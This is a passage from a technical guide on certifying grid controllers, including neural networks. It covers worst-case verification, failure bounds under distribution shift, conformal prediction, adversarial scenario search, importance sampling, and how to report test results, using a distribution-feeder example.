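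The upper bound comes from a specific harmful load change. By Farkas' lemma, from linear programming, a set of linear limits is impossible to satisfy if and only if some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. A solver searches for the load change and the weights together. This finds harmful changes quickly but can rarely prove that no smaller one exists. On a 14-bus grid, the solver's own lower bound was still zero after an hour of computing.

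The two bounds agreed to within 1% on six of seven test grids, in less than half a second each. In the 57-bus case, the harmful change was a set of very small increases and decreases spread over many loads, which a tester who only scales the total load would never try.

On the 118-bus grid, the smallest known harmful change had a squared size of 0.580, while the best linear rule gave a lower bound of only 0.409. The solver proved that no linear rule can do better, so closing the gap would require either finding a smaller harmful change or using a more flexible rule. Chevalier and Wheeler do not expect the method to work well on grids with many thousands of nodes, and they leave the full AC equations to future work.

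### Where the proofs run into limits

The size of the neural network is less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. By 2023, the leading verifiers could handle tens of thousands of neurons, according to Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis. The grid's AC equations are harder to handle because they multiply voltages together and contain sines and cosines, so linear bounds on them are loose unless the verifier splits the range many times. The same researchers cite earlier work on neural networks that approximate AC optimisation, in which verification took up to five hours even on small power systems.

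Many proofs therefore use a simplified grid model. The inverter certificate relies on linearised equations that leave out line losses, and the load-change study uses the DC approximation. If the tester knows the simplified model's largest possible error, the proof can use tighter limits to allow for it. Otherwise, the guarantee applies only to the simplified model.

Long periods are hard to verify because each step starts from the bounds of the previous one. If the uncertainty in the state grew by 5% at every five-minute step, it would be more than a million times larger after the 288 steps of one day. An invariant set avoids this growth because the tester only has to show that the state can't leave the set. But finding one gets harder with more state variables. The pendulum and its controller have four, while a feeder with many batteries and inverters can have hundreds.

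An invariant set also does not account for the time of day. The inverter certificate allows each customer's power to follow any path within its bounds, including maximum solar output at midnight. A controller can therefore fail the test because of scenarios that could never happen, even if it is safe in all the others. If the solver finds no ellipsoid, the method could not certify the feeder, but the feeder may still be safe.

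### Which set?

A worst-case guarantee does not depend on how often each condition occurs. If a proof covered every clear day with low load, for instance, it would still hold if such days became more common. The tester has to identify a set that the operating days will stay in, but does not need to know their distribution.

The guarantee covers only that set. A controller proved safe for every load within 5% of its sampled value may fail at 6%, and the proof does not show how likely the load is to vary that much. Widening the set makes a proof harder to obtain, and at some point impossible. When Su and Zhao raised the permitted variation from 5% toward 10%, the search found that the classification changed around almost all of their random operating points.

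Readers can easily overlook how narrow a stated set is. In the inverter study, the five customers' inverters generate 20.5 kilowatts in total, but the bounds allow the customers to export no more than 5.2 kilowatts combined. If most residents are out on a clear day, exports will exceed this limit and the certificate will no longer apply. The feeder may still be safe, because its lines have little resistance and, by the same linear equations, the extra export would raise the last customer's voltage by only about 0.6 volts. But the tester would have to compute a new certificate with wider bounds to prove it.

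## Certificates that allow for a stated shift in distribution

Some certificates allow the operating distribution to differ from the calibration distribution by a stated amount, which places them between a worst-case guarantee and an ordinary statistical certificate. The tester chooses a measure of distance between distributions, sets a maximum distance, called the radius, and computes a failure bound that holds for every distribution within that radius of the calibration distribution.

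Let P be the calibration distribution, Q the operating distribution and F the event that the controller violates a limit. From the 1,000 clean days on the feeder, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that P(F) is at most 0.3%. Each bound on Q(F) given below increases with P(F), so the tester can substitute 0.3% for P(F) and keep the same confidence.

### Three distances that compare probabilities

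The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. F is one such event, so

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV

If the distance is at most 0.05, the bound is 5.3%. This allows for the case where 5% of operating days are of a kind that nobody sampled and the controller fails on all of them.

The likelihood ratio v(ω) is the number of times more likely a scenario ω is under Q than under P. Q(F) is the average of v(ω) under P, counting only the failing scenarios. If v never exceeds B, then

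Q(F) ≤ B · P(F)

With B = 5, the bound is 1.5%.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln v(ω) over operating days, in units called nats. A limit on this average permits a high ratio on a small share of days. Sorting all scenarios into failures and passes cannot increase the divergence, so the failure rates p = P(F) and q = Q(F) must satisfy

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

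The bound is the largest q for which this holds, and the tester has to find it numerically. For p = 0.003 and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the bound is about 5.2%.

A longer test improves these bounds by very different amounts. With 10,000 clean days instead of 1,000, the bound on P(F) falls to 0.03%.

| Stated limit on the shift | Bound from 1,000 clean days | Bound from 10,000 clean days |
|---|---|---|
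| Total variation 0.05 | 5.3% | 5.03% |
| Likelihood ratio 5 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| KL divergence 0.1 nats | 5.2% | 2.8% |

The three limits in the table do not describe the same shift, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. They can be compared on the earlier case, in which clear days with low load rise from 1% to 20% of all days and the controller's failure rate rises from 0.3% to 6%. The total variation distance is 0.19, which gives a bound of 19.3% on the failure rate. The highest likelihood ratio is 20, which gives 6.0%, and the divergence is 0.43 nats, which gives 14.4%. The likelihood-ratio bound equals the actual failure rate because all the failures occur on the type of day whose share grew most. The other two bounds are higher because they also allow for worse shifts of the same size.

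However, the likelihood ratio and the divergence become infinite if operation includes conditions that have zero probability under P. Total variation stays finite, but it ignores how similar two scenarios are. If every solar site on the feeder gains 1% in capacity, an operating day may never exactly match a sampled one. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, although the change is harmless on most days.

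### Reweighting the calibration days

If the tester knows the likelihood ratio of every scenario, and not just the maximum ratio, they can adjust the old test results to the new distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method, called weighted conformal prediction. It weights each calibration score in proportion to its scenario's likelihood ratio. It also includes the new day's weight, treating that day's score as infinitely high.

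In the feeder example, the ten clear days with low load each get a weight of 20, and the other 990 days each get about 0.81. Suppose the ten clear days also have the highest scores, and the tester wants a threshold that a new day exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. If the new day is clear with low load, the total weight is 1,020, and at most 51 of it may lie above the threshold. The new day takes up 20 of that, and the day with the highest calibration score takes up another 20. A third clear day would bring the total to 60, so the threshold is the second-highest score. Without weights, it would be the fiftieth-highest. For a target of 1%, the limit is 10.2, which is less than the new day's own weight, so no finite threshold exists. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with a similar case of two groups whose frequencies change.

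The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of each condition can change but the distribution of scores under that condition stays the same. *KMM-CP* (2026) also states that the calibration distribution must cover everything that can occur in operation.

The 5% is again an average over all possible calibration samples. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) derives bounds for the sample the tester actually has. If the likelihood ratio is at most 4 and the tester wants 95% confidence in a 5% target, one inequality needs at least 9,600 calibration points to give a usable threshold, and a sharper inequality needs at least 1,100.

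The effective sample size can depend on an average ratio instead of the highest one. In Pournaderi's running example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the new population, so its ratio is about 21. For a 5% target, the ratio is averaged over the 5% of the new population where it is highest, which gives 5.2. The sample therefore counts as roughly a fifth of its size instead of a twenty-first. For the feeder, clear days with low load make up 20% of the new distribution, more than the 5% target, so the average equals the highest ratio and the 1,000 days count as about 50.

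Pournaderi also describes a method by Park and colleagues that shows this loss directly. It keeps each calibration day with probability v/B and discards the rest. On the feeder, it would keep all ten clear days and about 40 others, which matches the new mix. Fifty clean days give an upper bound of 5.8%, almost the same as the 6.0% from multiplying 0.30% by 20.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the ratios. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that the resulting loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the ratios. If the tester expects clear days with low load to make up 10% of all days and they make up 20%, this limit is ten percentage points. A loss of that size could far exceed the failure rate that any certificate for rare failures is meant to bound.

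### When every scenario moves a little

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar scenarios are. W₁ is the smallest average distance between paired days, over all ways of pairing operating days with calibration days. W_p is the p-th root of the smallest average p-th power of that distance. The tester chooses the distance d between two scenarios, for example the largest difference in load at any time of day.

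The bound also needs a limit on how fast the safety score S can change. S is L-Lipschitz if its values for two scenarios never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Now take any radius r for a single pair. If the operating day fails, at least one of two things must be true:

- The two days are more than r apart. By Markov's inequality, this happens with a probability of at most (W_p/r)ᵖ.

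- The two days are at most r apart. The calibration day's score is then higher than −Lr, because the score cannot have changed by more than Lr.

Adding the two probabilities gives

Q(S > 0) ≤ P(S > −Lr) + (W_p/r)ᵖ

The tester therefore has to count near misses as well as failures. On the feeder, a load change of 1 per unit moves the far-end voltage by 0.04, which moves the score by 0.8, so L is 0.8 as long as the controller never makes the change worse. Suppose W₂ is 0.01, about 1% of the midday load. The table shows three controllers that completed 1,000 days without a violation. Their low voltages stayed at least as far from the lower limit.

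| Highest voltage in the test | Largest usable r | Chance that paired days are further apart | Bound on Q(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.049 | 0.025 | 16% | 16.3% |
| 1.046 | 0.10 | 1% | 1.3% |
| 1.040 | 0.25 | 0.16% | 0.46% |

All three have the same ordinary certificate of 0.30%. But the midday controller from the earlier example, which lets the voltage rise to 1.049, leaves so little margin that a small shift in load could cause frequent violations. (The tester has to choose r before drawing the sample, or divide the error allowance δ among the values tried.)

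A usable value of L can be hard to find. At the midday operating point, where the inverters are almost at capacity, a small rise in solar output moves the voltage 14.5 times as much as an equal fall in load. This factor grows without limit as the output approaches the inverters' capacity. If a relay can trip during the run, the score jumps and no finite L exists.

### Raising the threshold by the largest change in score

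A tester who knows that every scenario will stay close to a sampled one can drop the second term of the Wasserstein bound. Adversarially robust conformal prediction works this way. If no permitted change can raise a score by more than M, the tester adds M to the usual conformal threshold. On the feeder, the earlier threshold of −0.12 left a voltage margin of 0.006 per unit. If the load can also differ from its sampled value by up to 0.05 per unit, M is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the threshold rises to −0.08 and the margin falls to 0.004 per unit.

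*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) credits the rule to Gendler and colleagues, who bounded M by averaging the score over random noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead computes the range of possible scores with a neural-network verifier. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. All three works concern neural-network predictions on inputs that someone has altered. For a grid controller, M is much harder to bound because it has to cover the whole closed-loop run.

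*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to shift caused by the controller itself. The paper's controllers use a control barrier function, which is positive or zero exactly where the system is safe. At every moment, the controller chooses the action closest to a preferred one, among those that keep this function from falling too fast. Its model of the system is imperfect, so it adds a robustness margin for the model's error.

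The margin can come from conformal prediction. The developer runs a controller many times, records the largest model error in each run, and takes a high quantile of these errors as the margin. But a controller with a new margin acts differently and visits other states, where the model errors may be larger than those recorded.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that this can make a safe system unsafe. The state has to stay at or above zero, and the model has the wrong sign for the control action's effect. Under the original controller, which always applies the same action, the state rises and never leaves the safe region. The controller with the conformal margin applies a stronger action to raise the state, which lowers it instead. With the values they use, the probability of staying safe falls from 100% to zero.

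Their remedy updates the margin in rounds. In each round, they run the current controller, compute the conformal threshold q from the new runs, and choose a new margin r′ that satisfies

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|

Here r is the current margin, and κ limits how much the model error can change per unit of change in the margin. The term κ · |r′ − r| replaces M, so a larger update needs a larger allowance. For κ below 1/3, the margin provably settles close to a fixed value, up to sampling error.

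In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within two rounds and settled there. The target was to keep the model error below the margin in at least 90% of runs. The updated margin did so in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% for a margin recomputed each round without the allowance and 66.8% for one computed only once. The formula sets q to the third-highest of 200 calibration scores, which should cover about 98.5% of runs if the distribution does not shift, so the shift clearly mattered.

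All three versions still avoided every obstacle, so the maze experiment shows a loss of the statistical guarantee but not a loss of safety. On an inverted pendulum, a margin computed once worked well. The theoretical value of κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it could become useless for a full day of grid operation, which none of the tests covered.

### A certificate for virtual energy storage

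In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) allow for both perturbed samples and a shifted distribution in an energy storage problem. The manager of a parking lot uses the batteries of parked electric cars to store energy for a community with its own generation. Cars that leave take energy with them and reduce the storage capacity. The manager has to decide how much energy to buy or sell in each of 12 time steps before knowing these losses and capacities.

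A schedule fails if the stored energy exceeds the available capacity at any step or doesn't cover the losses. Pantazis and colleagues compute the schedule from N sampled scenarios and six perturbed versions of each. The schedule may violate some sampled constraints, but a weight ρ sets the size of the penalty for each violation. A higher ρ gives a safer and usually less profitable schedule.

The certificate relies on a theorem by Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*. They use the same pairing argument as above but do not need a Lipschitz constant. Instead, they use the robust failure rate, the probability that a sampled scenario has at least one failing version within distance R. If the Wasserstein distance W₁ is at most μ, then

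operating failure rate ≤ robust failure rate + μ/R

This inequality holds for any fixed decision, so it also applies to a frozen neural network. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the robust failure rate, but only if the design problem is convex. This bound requires no separate test data, and it rises with the number of samples that have a failing version nearby or lie exactly on a constraint of the schedule.

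The tester can choose any value of R because the inequality holds for all of them. A larger R reduces μ/R but can include more failing versions. μ is a claim about the actual distance, and the certificate does not hold if that distance is larger than μ.

Pantazis and colleagues set μ to 0.001 and tried 30 values of R between 0.003 and 0.25, so the shift term μ/R ranged from 33% to 0.4%. They divided the error allowance of 10⁻⁵ equally among the 30 values and kept the R with the lowest total. For N = 500, 1,000 and 2,000, they then tested the schedules on 40 shifted distributions, with 10,000 scenarios each.

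The robust schedule's average violation rate stayed below its certified level at every sample size. A schedule computed without perturbed samples had a much higher violation rate, which at N = 2,000 exceeded the level certified for the robust schedule. But an average over 40 distributions is a lenient check, because the certificate is meant to hold for each distribution separately.

The certified shift is also very small. The simulated losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 per time step. Raising the loss in every step by 0.0003, or 0.3% of a standard deviation, uses up the allowance of 0.001. The losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of them are negative, which would mean that departing cars leave energy behind. The model has no grid constraints such as voltage limits, which Pantazis and colleagues leave to future work.

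Campi and colleagues give a better idea of how tight such bounds are. They drew 500 random points from a disk and constructed the smallest convex shape around them, counting any new point outside the shape as a failure. For μ = 0.001, the bound was 20.9%, including about 4 percentage points from the shift term. Two unfavourable shifts of the permitted size, which they built themselves, gave failure rates of 7.2% and 11.8%. With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the bound was 6.6%, and similar shifts gave 2.6% and 3.7%. The bounds were thus between 1.8 and 2.9 times the failure rates that the researchers could produce.

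### Where the radius comes from

Before deployment, the tester has no data from the operating distribution. Records from an older controller help with load and weather, but not with the shift that the new controller causes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that methods based on a divergence or Wasserstein distance require knowing the set of possible distributions exactly.

The radius is hard to estimate even with data from after deployment. Suppose the first 30 days of operation include no clear day with low load. The true share of such days could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. They made up 1% of the calibration distribution, so the tester can't rule out a likelihood ratio of 9.5 for this type of day, let alone for types that nobody has defined.

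Total variation is no easier to estimate. Two samples of 1,000 days will have no days in common even if they come from the same distribution, so a direct comparison would give the maximum distance of 1. Grouping similar days avoids this, but the estimate then depends on how the days are grouped.

For the Wasserstein distance, the sampling error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/k), where k is the number of independent quantities that describe a scenario. With six quantities, ten times as many days reduce the error by only about a third. With the 11,520 values of a full feeder scenario, more data would make practically no difference.

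The bound quickly becomes uninformative if a cautious tester chooses a large radius. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises the feeder's bound from 0.3% to 30%, and a ratio above 333 raises it past 100%. A divergence of 1 nat gives a bound of 27%.

An oversized set also costs money if operators plan for it. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how much reserve capacity to schedule 15 minutes ahead. The usual approach plans for a set large enough to contain the actual renewable output with a chosen probability. In the paper's tests, this approach exceeded the reliability target by more than 11 percentage points and raised operating costs. Sizing the set by how often grid constraints were violated brought reliability within about three percentage points of the target. Coverage alone is a poor guide to a set's size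 because many outcomes outside the set do no harm. But the method was calibrated on past data, so it does not show how far future conditions will depart from that data.

Repeated measurements under nominally identical conditions give a firmer basis for choosing the perturbation set. Campi and colleagues used data from 16 flights of a NASA model aircraft to predict its lift during a stall. They based the perturbation set on the typical differences between flights and built the predictor from 12 of the flights. Its certified error rate was at most 3.2% without perturbations and 12.0% with them. On the other four flights, it was wrong 1.9% of the time. A more robust predictor, with an 18% wider band, had a certified error rate of at most 2.9% with perturbations.

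A grid operator could similarly measure how much load and weather differ between past years, and set the radius to at least the largest difference. This would cover ordinary variation between years, but not a new data centre or a controller that has never run before.

### What a stress test can contribute

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes stress testing as evaluation under the least favourable distribution within a stated set around a nominal one. Such a test cannot determine how far conditions will shift, but it can help in several ways when the tester chooses the set's radius.

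The radius has to cover at least the changes that planners expect. If they expect the highest export on the feeder to rise from 0.6 to 0.75 per unit during the life of the certificate, the radius has to cover an increase of 0.15. The voltage margin needed then depends heavily on how the tester describes this increase. If the tester states that no export rises by more than 0.15, a margin of 0.006 per unit is enough for a controller that does nothing. If the tester states only that W₂ is 0.15, keeping the second term of the Wasserstein bound at 1% requires r = 1.5 and a margin of 0.06, which is more than half the width of the permitted band.

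Stress tests can also reduce the question to a single number, the share of days on which the controller might fail. If a search finds failures only on clear days with low load, and a proof or a large separate sample supports the claim that other days are safe, the tester needs only an upper limit on the share of clear, low-load days, rather than a distance between whole distributions. A meteorologist can give a reasoned limit for that share, but would struggle to give one for a divergence between distributions.

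For each sampled day, the tester can search for the smallest change that causes a violation. The share of days on which a change within distance R causes a violation estimates the robust failure rate without a Lipschitz constant. Campi and colleagues suggest plotting the risk bound against the strength of the perturbation, to show how much the design tolerates and whether the risk jumps at some point. But if the search misses failures, the estimated rate may be too low and the bound based on it may be false. A valid bound therefore needs a proof, for each sampled day, of whether any change within R causes a violation.

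The tester can also reverse the calculation and report the largest shift that the certificate tolerates. Suppose an authority accepts failures on 1% of days. The feeder certificate starts from 0.3%, so it tolerates a total variation distance of 0.007, a likelihood ratio of 3.3 or a divergence of 0.005 nats. The likelihood ratio is the easiest to discuss with engineers, because they can name types of day that might become more than 3.3 times as common. Clear days with low load, for example, would reach that limit if they rose from 1% to 3.3% of the year, which the closure of one factory could cause.

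## Reporting worst-case results together with statistical bounds

A tester who has sampled 1,000 days and also searched for failures has two results for the same feeder controller, though whoever has to approve it would probably prefer a single figure. The tester can conclude from the sampled days, with 95% confidence, that the controller fails on at most 0.30% of days from the calibration distribution. The search found that one permitted change to one midday hour pushes the voltage to 1.0516 per unit, which gives a safety score of 0.032.

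### Why the two results do not average

Averaging 0.30% and 0.032 would require a weight to convert between days and volts, and the choice of weight could decide which of two controllers looks safer. The two results also respond differently to further work. More days without a failure lower the bound on the failure rate, while more searching can only raise the worst score found. If a developer makes a failure half as frequent, the failure rate halves but the worst case does not change.

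Power engineers sometimes use a single index. *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties* (Anton and Ilić, 2026) describes risk-based assessments that combine the probability of each outage with its severity. In such an index, an outage that cuts off 1,000 megawatts with a probability of one in a thousand counts the same as one that cuts off 10 megawatts with a probability of one in ten, though operators may care a great deal about the difference. The index also needs a probability for every event, and a failure found by a search usually has none.

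The 2020 paper *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* compares the safety level that holds for every input with the level that holds with probability 1 − ε. The first can never exceed the second, and they are equal when ε is zero, so a worst case is the extreme case of a probabilistic statement. If a tester mixes the worst-case level with a level for a larger ε, the result can't be interpreted as either one.

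Worst-case and statistical analysis can still be combined if each applies to different variables. He and colleagues separate "naturalistic" variables such as the weather, which hardly depend on the system under test, from "adversarial" ones, which depend on it strongly. They average over the naturalistic variables and assume the reasonable worst case for the adversarial ones. The robust failure rate has the same structure, because it averages over sampled days and takes the worst permitted version of each.

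### Attacking every sampled day

To bound the robust failure rate, the tester draws fresh days from the calibration distribution. The tester first runs each day unchanged, then searches the perturbation set for a version on which the controller fails. If the search finds none, a verifier tries to prove that no such version exists.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for classifiers, sampling inputs and applying a local robustness check to each one. The required sample size does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so a feeder scenario with 11,520 values would need no more samples than one with six, although each check may take much longer.

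Suppose the feeder controller passes all 1,000 fresh days unchanged, and the search and the verifier then give these illustrative results:

| Result | Days | Does a permitted change cause a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Search found a failing version | 40 | Yes |
| Verifier proved all versions safe | 850 | No |
| Neither succeeded | 110 | Unknown |

The number of vulnerable days in the sample is between 40 and 150. The exact number is unknown because a case remains undecided when both the search for a violation and the proof of safety fail, as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) explains.

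The tester then allows for sampling error at both ends. With an error allowance of 2.5% for each limit, the Clopper-Pearson formulas give

lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(40, 961) = 2.9%

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(151, 850) = 17.4%

With 95% joint confidence, the robust failure rate is between 2.9% and 17.4%. For the bound on the ordinary failure rate to hold at the same time, the 5% error probability has to cover three limits. Splitting it equally gives an ordinary failure rate of at most 0.41% and a robust failure rate between 2.8% and 17.6%.

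Most of the range's width comes from the 110 undecided days. The upper limit would fall to 5.4% if the verifier proved all of them safe, and the lower limit would rise to 12.8% if the search found a failure on every one. Ten times as many days with the same proportions would only narrow the range to 3.6–15.7%, so extra computing time is better used on the undecided days.

Bounds from real tests can be much tighter when the problem is small. In Su and Zhao's check of a stability classifier, the search succeeded on 63.4% of 1,000 operating points and 0.4% stayed undecided. By the same formulas, the share of vulnerable points is between 60.3% and 66.8%. That test covered single predictions, not a whole day of control, so the 850 proofs in the feeder example are optimistic for current tools.

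With a vendor's sealed controller, the tester can't produce proofs. The lower limit stays at 2.9%, but the upper limit rises to 100%, because all of the other 960 days might have an undiscovered failing version. The tester can still state with 95% confidence that this search would find a failure on at most 5.2% of new days. That figure is useful for comparing controllers, but a better search could find failures on a larger share of days.

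### Failure as a curve

A robust failure rate depends on the size of the perturbation set, which engineers may reasonably disagree about. The tester can avoid committing to a single size by repeating the analysis for smaller versions of the set. At 50% scale, for example, the load may vary by 2.5% instead of 5%, the inverters may react up to 5 seconds late instead of 10, and up to a tenth of their reactive capability may be missing. The range of possible cloud arrival times stays the same.

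The counts in this table are again illustrative. Each row's limits hold with 95% confidence for that row alone.

| Scale of the set | Days with a found failure | Days not proved safe | Limits on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.30% |
| 25% | 2 | 15 | 0.02% to 2.5% |
| 50% | 9 | 40 | 0.41% to 5.4% |
| 75% | 22 | 85 | 1.4% to 10.4% |
| 100% | 40 | 150 | 2.9% to 17.4% |

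At 0%, a single simulation determines each day's result, so no verifier is needed. An operator with good records of inverter faults might decide that the 50% row covers those faults. But an operator who chooses the row after seeing the results needs limits that hold for all rows together. Dividing the 5% among the nine limits widens the range in the last row only slightly, to between 2.6% and 18.1%.

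A sudden rise between two rows would be a reason to look for a threshold, such as a relay setting, that the larger changes cross. The tester can also draw a separate curve for each parameter, because scaling all six together pairs a 2.5% change in load with a 5-second delay only by convention.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also reports a curve, but its curve describes how likely a random perturbation of an input is to break a robustness criterion. The algorithm estimates this probability for each input in a random sample. To save time, it uses a slow rare-event method on only some of the inputs and fits a linear model that predicts the probability for the rest from the size of their margins. The curve is the cumulative function of these estimates over the whole sample. An input with one failing version in a billion counts as almost safe on this curve but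 as a failure in the robust failure rate. Because the linear model can be wrong, the curve is also only an estimate, without the guarantee of the limits above.

### Using found failures to guide sampling

The controller may fail so rarely in ordinary operation that randomly sampled days seldom include a failure. Most of the data then carry little information about failures, a problem that He and colleagues call the curse of rarity. Known failures can help by showing which conditions deserve more attention.

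Importance sampling draws these conditions more often than the calibration distribution does, then gives each draw a weight that cancels the excess. Let p(ω) be the probability of a scenario under the calibration distribution and q(ω) its probability in the new test. Then

failure rate = Σ p(ω) · F(ω) = Σ q(ω) · [p(ω)/q(ω)] · F(ω)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws N scenarios from q, adds up the weights p/q of those that fail, and divides by N.

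Suppose the search found failures mainly on clear days with low load, which make up 1% of the calibration distribution. The tester raises their share of the sample to 50%. Each such day gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other day gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 150 of the 1,000 sampled days fail, all of them clear with low load, the estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.3%. Its standard error is about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would need about 59,000 days to match this precision.

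A test that concentrates too heavily on known failures can miss others. If clear days with low load made up 99% of the test, only about ten other days would remain, each with a weight of 99. If the controller also failed on 1% of all other days, the true failure rate would be about 1.3%, but there would be a 90% chance that the test included none of these additional failures and gave an estimate near 0.3%. Drawing at least half of the scenarios from the original distribution is a simple way to protect against this, because it keeps every weight at or below 2.

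A precise estimate also does not guarantee a low upper bound. The plain Clopper-Pearson formula does not apply to weighted failures, but the tester can use it for each type of day and combine the results. With 500 days of each type and 150 failures on the clear days with low load, the bound is 1.07% at 95% confidence. Those days contribute 0.34 percentage points. Ordinary days contribute the other 0.73, because they make up 99% of the year and 500 days without a failure are weak evidence about them. If a proof ruled out failures on ordinary days, the bound would be 0.34%.

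Importance sampling works best when it changes the distributions of only a few quantities. If the tester shifts six independent, normally distributed quantities by half a standard deviation each, the weights become uneven enough that 1,000 draws count as roughly 220, a reduction by a factor of about 4.5. If the tester shifts all 11,520 values of a feeder scenario by just a tenth of a standard deviation each, that factor becomes e¹¹⁵, and practically all the weight falls on a single draw.

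The weights restore the calibration distribution, including its omissions. If that distribution contains no delayed inverters, every scenario with one gets a weight of zero, no matter how badly the controller fails in it.

### Separate bounds for stress regimes

Failures that the calibration distribution omits, or whose frequency is unknown, need a separate test. The tester defines a set of stress regimes, draws a sample from each, and reports a bound for each. The following illustrative bounds hold jointly with 95% confidence.

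| Regime | Runs | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 1,000 | 0 | 0.44% |
| Clear sky, low load | 300 | 90 | 36.3% |
| Passing clouds, slow inverters | 300 | 6 | 4.7% |
| Half the inverters offline | 300 | 0 | 1.45% |

A planner can multiply each bound by the share of days expected in that regime and add up the products. Days outside the listed regimes count in full, since the controller might fail on all of them. With shares of 96%, 1%, 2% and 0.5%, and another 0.5% unlisted, the total is 1.4%. The unlisted 0.5% contributes more than any one of the four regimes. If clear days with low load rise from 1% to 20% and ordinary days fall from 96% to 77%, the total becomes 8.2%.

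The regimes must not overlap, and the tester must define them in advance using external conditions. A regime such as "days on which the controller performs poorly" would make every other regime look safe by definition.

The planner still needs an estimate of each regime's share. Where data are limited, Anton and Ilić bound the probability of violating a grid limit with Cantelli's inequality, which requires only a mean and a variance. The same inequality can bound a regime's share. If the midday load averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a load of 0.7 is three standard deviations below the mean, so the share of days with a load below 0.7 is at most 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%. Under a normal distribution, it would be 0.13%. The planner should use the lower figure only with good evidence about the distribution's tail.

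### Rules for reusing samples

All of these figures depend on keeping failures found by search out of the calibration sample. If the tester added 40 found failures to 1,000 clean days, the apparent failure rate would be 3.8%, and searching for twice as long might double it. The rate would then reflect the tester's effort rather than any distribution of days. Dropping the 40 vulnerable days from the sample because they are "already known" would make the rate too low. Found failures belong in a separate collection that the tester reruns on every new version of the controller.

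The tester should also fix the attack, including the perturbation set, the search method and the number of runs, before drawing the fresh sample. A tester who shrinks the perturbation set after seeing the failures can obtain almost any failure rate. Changing the search method partway through does not invalidate the limits of 2.9% and 17.4%, because every failure found is real and every proof holds however the tester arrived at it. But it would invalidate the search's 5.2% success rate and any comparison between two controllers that faced different searches.

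A retrained controller needs to be tested on a new sample. Developers should train on the 40 vulnerable days, but the new controller may then cope with those days and still fail on similar ones, so passing the old sample is no longer independent evidence.

The harm from reusing a test sample depends on what the developer learns from the first test. If the first version fails and a second passes all 1,000 days of the same sample, the tester can account for the reuse by dividing the 5% error allowance among all the versions the developer might have submitted.

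| What the developer learned | Possible versions in total | Bound after a clean second test |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the first version failed | 2 | 0.37% |
| The number of failing days | 1,001 | 0.99% |
| Which numbered days failed, but not their contents | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 50% |

If the developer receives the scenarios themselves, this calculation gives no bound, because the second version could have memorised them. A tester who expects several rounds can therefore keep one sample secret and return only "pass" or "fail". The failures that developers need for debugging can come from a different sample.

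### What a test report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see which claim each number supports. The main results for the feeder fit in three lines, and the bounds in the first two hold jointly with 95% confidence.

| Quantity | Result | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure rate | At most 0.41% | Days from the calibration distribution |
| Robust failure rate | 2.8% to 17.6% | The same days, with any change in the six-parameter set |
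| Highest safety score found | 0.032 | Load 5% lower, a fifth of reactive capability missing |

The rest of the report has to make these lines checkable:

- the exact version of the controller, its surrounding rules and the simulator, with the time step and the definition of the safety score

- the origin and dates of the calibration data, and the conditions they are known to leave out

- the perturbation set, with a reason for each range

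- the search method, its number of runs, and whether it finds the failure in an older controller known to be faulty

- the number of days with found failures, proofs and no decision, and any runs in which the power flow did not converge

- the number of earlier versions tested on the same sample, and what their developers learned

- the parameters and random seeds needed to replay the worst scenarios

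*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists further checks that belong alongside the numbers. Its list for robustness and safety includes stress testing, deliberate fault injection, red teaming, monitoring for changes in the data, backup components and a way to hand control to a person. A failure on 3% of perturbed days is less serious if a simple voltage rule takes over within a second, so testers should report whether the test included that rule.

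Checklists alone don't show how strong the evidence is. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer has documented error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A controller with a robust failure rate of up to 17.6% and one with a rate below 1% could both receive a "yes".

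### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

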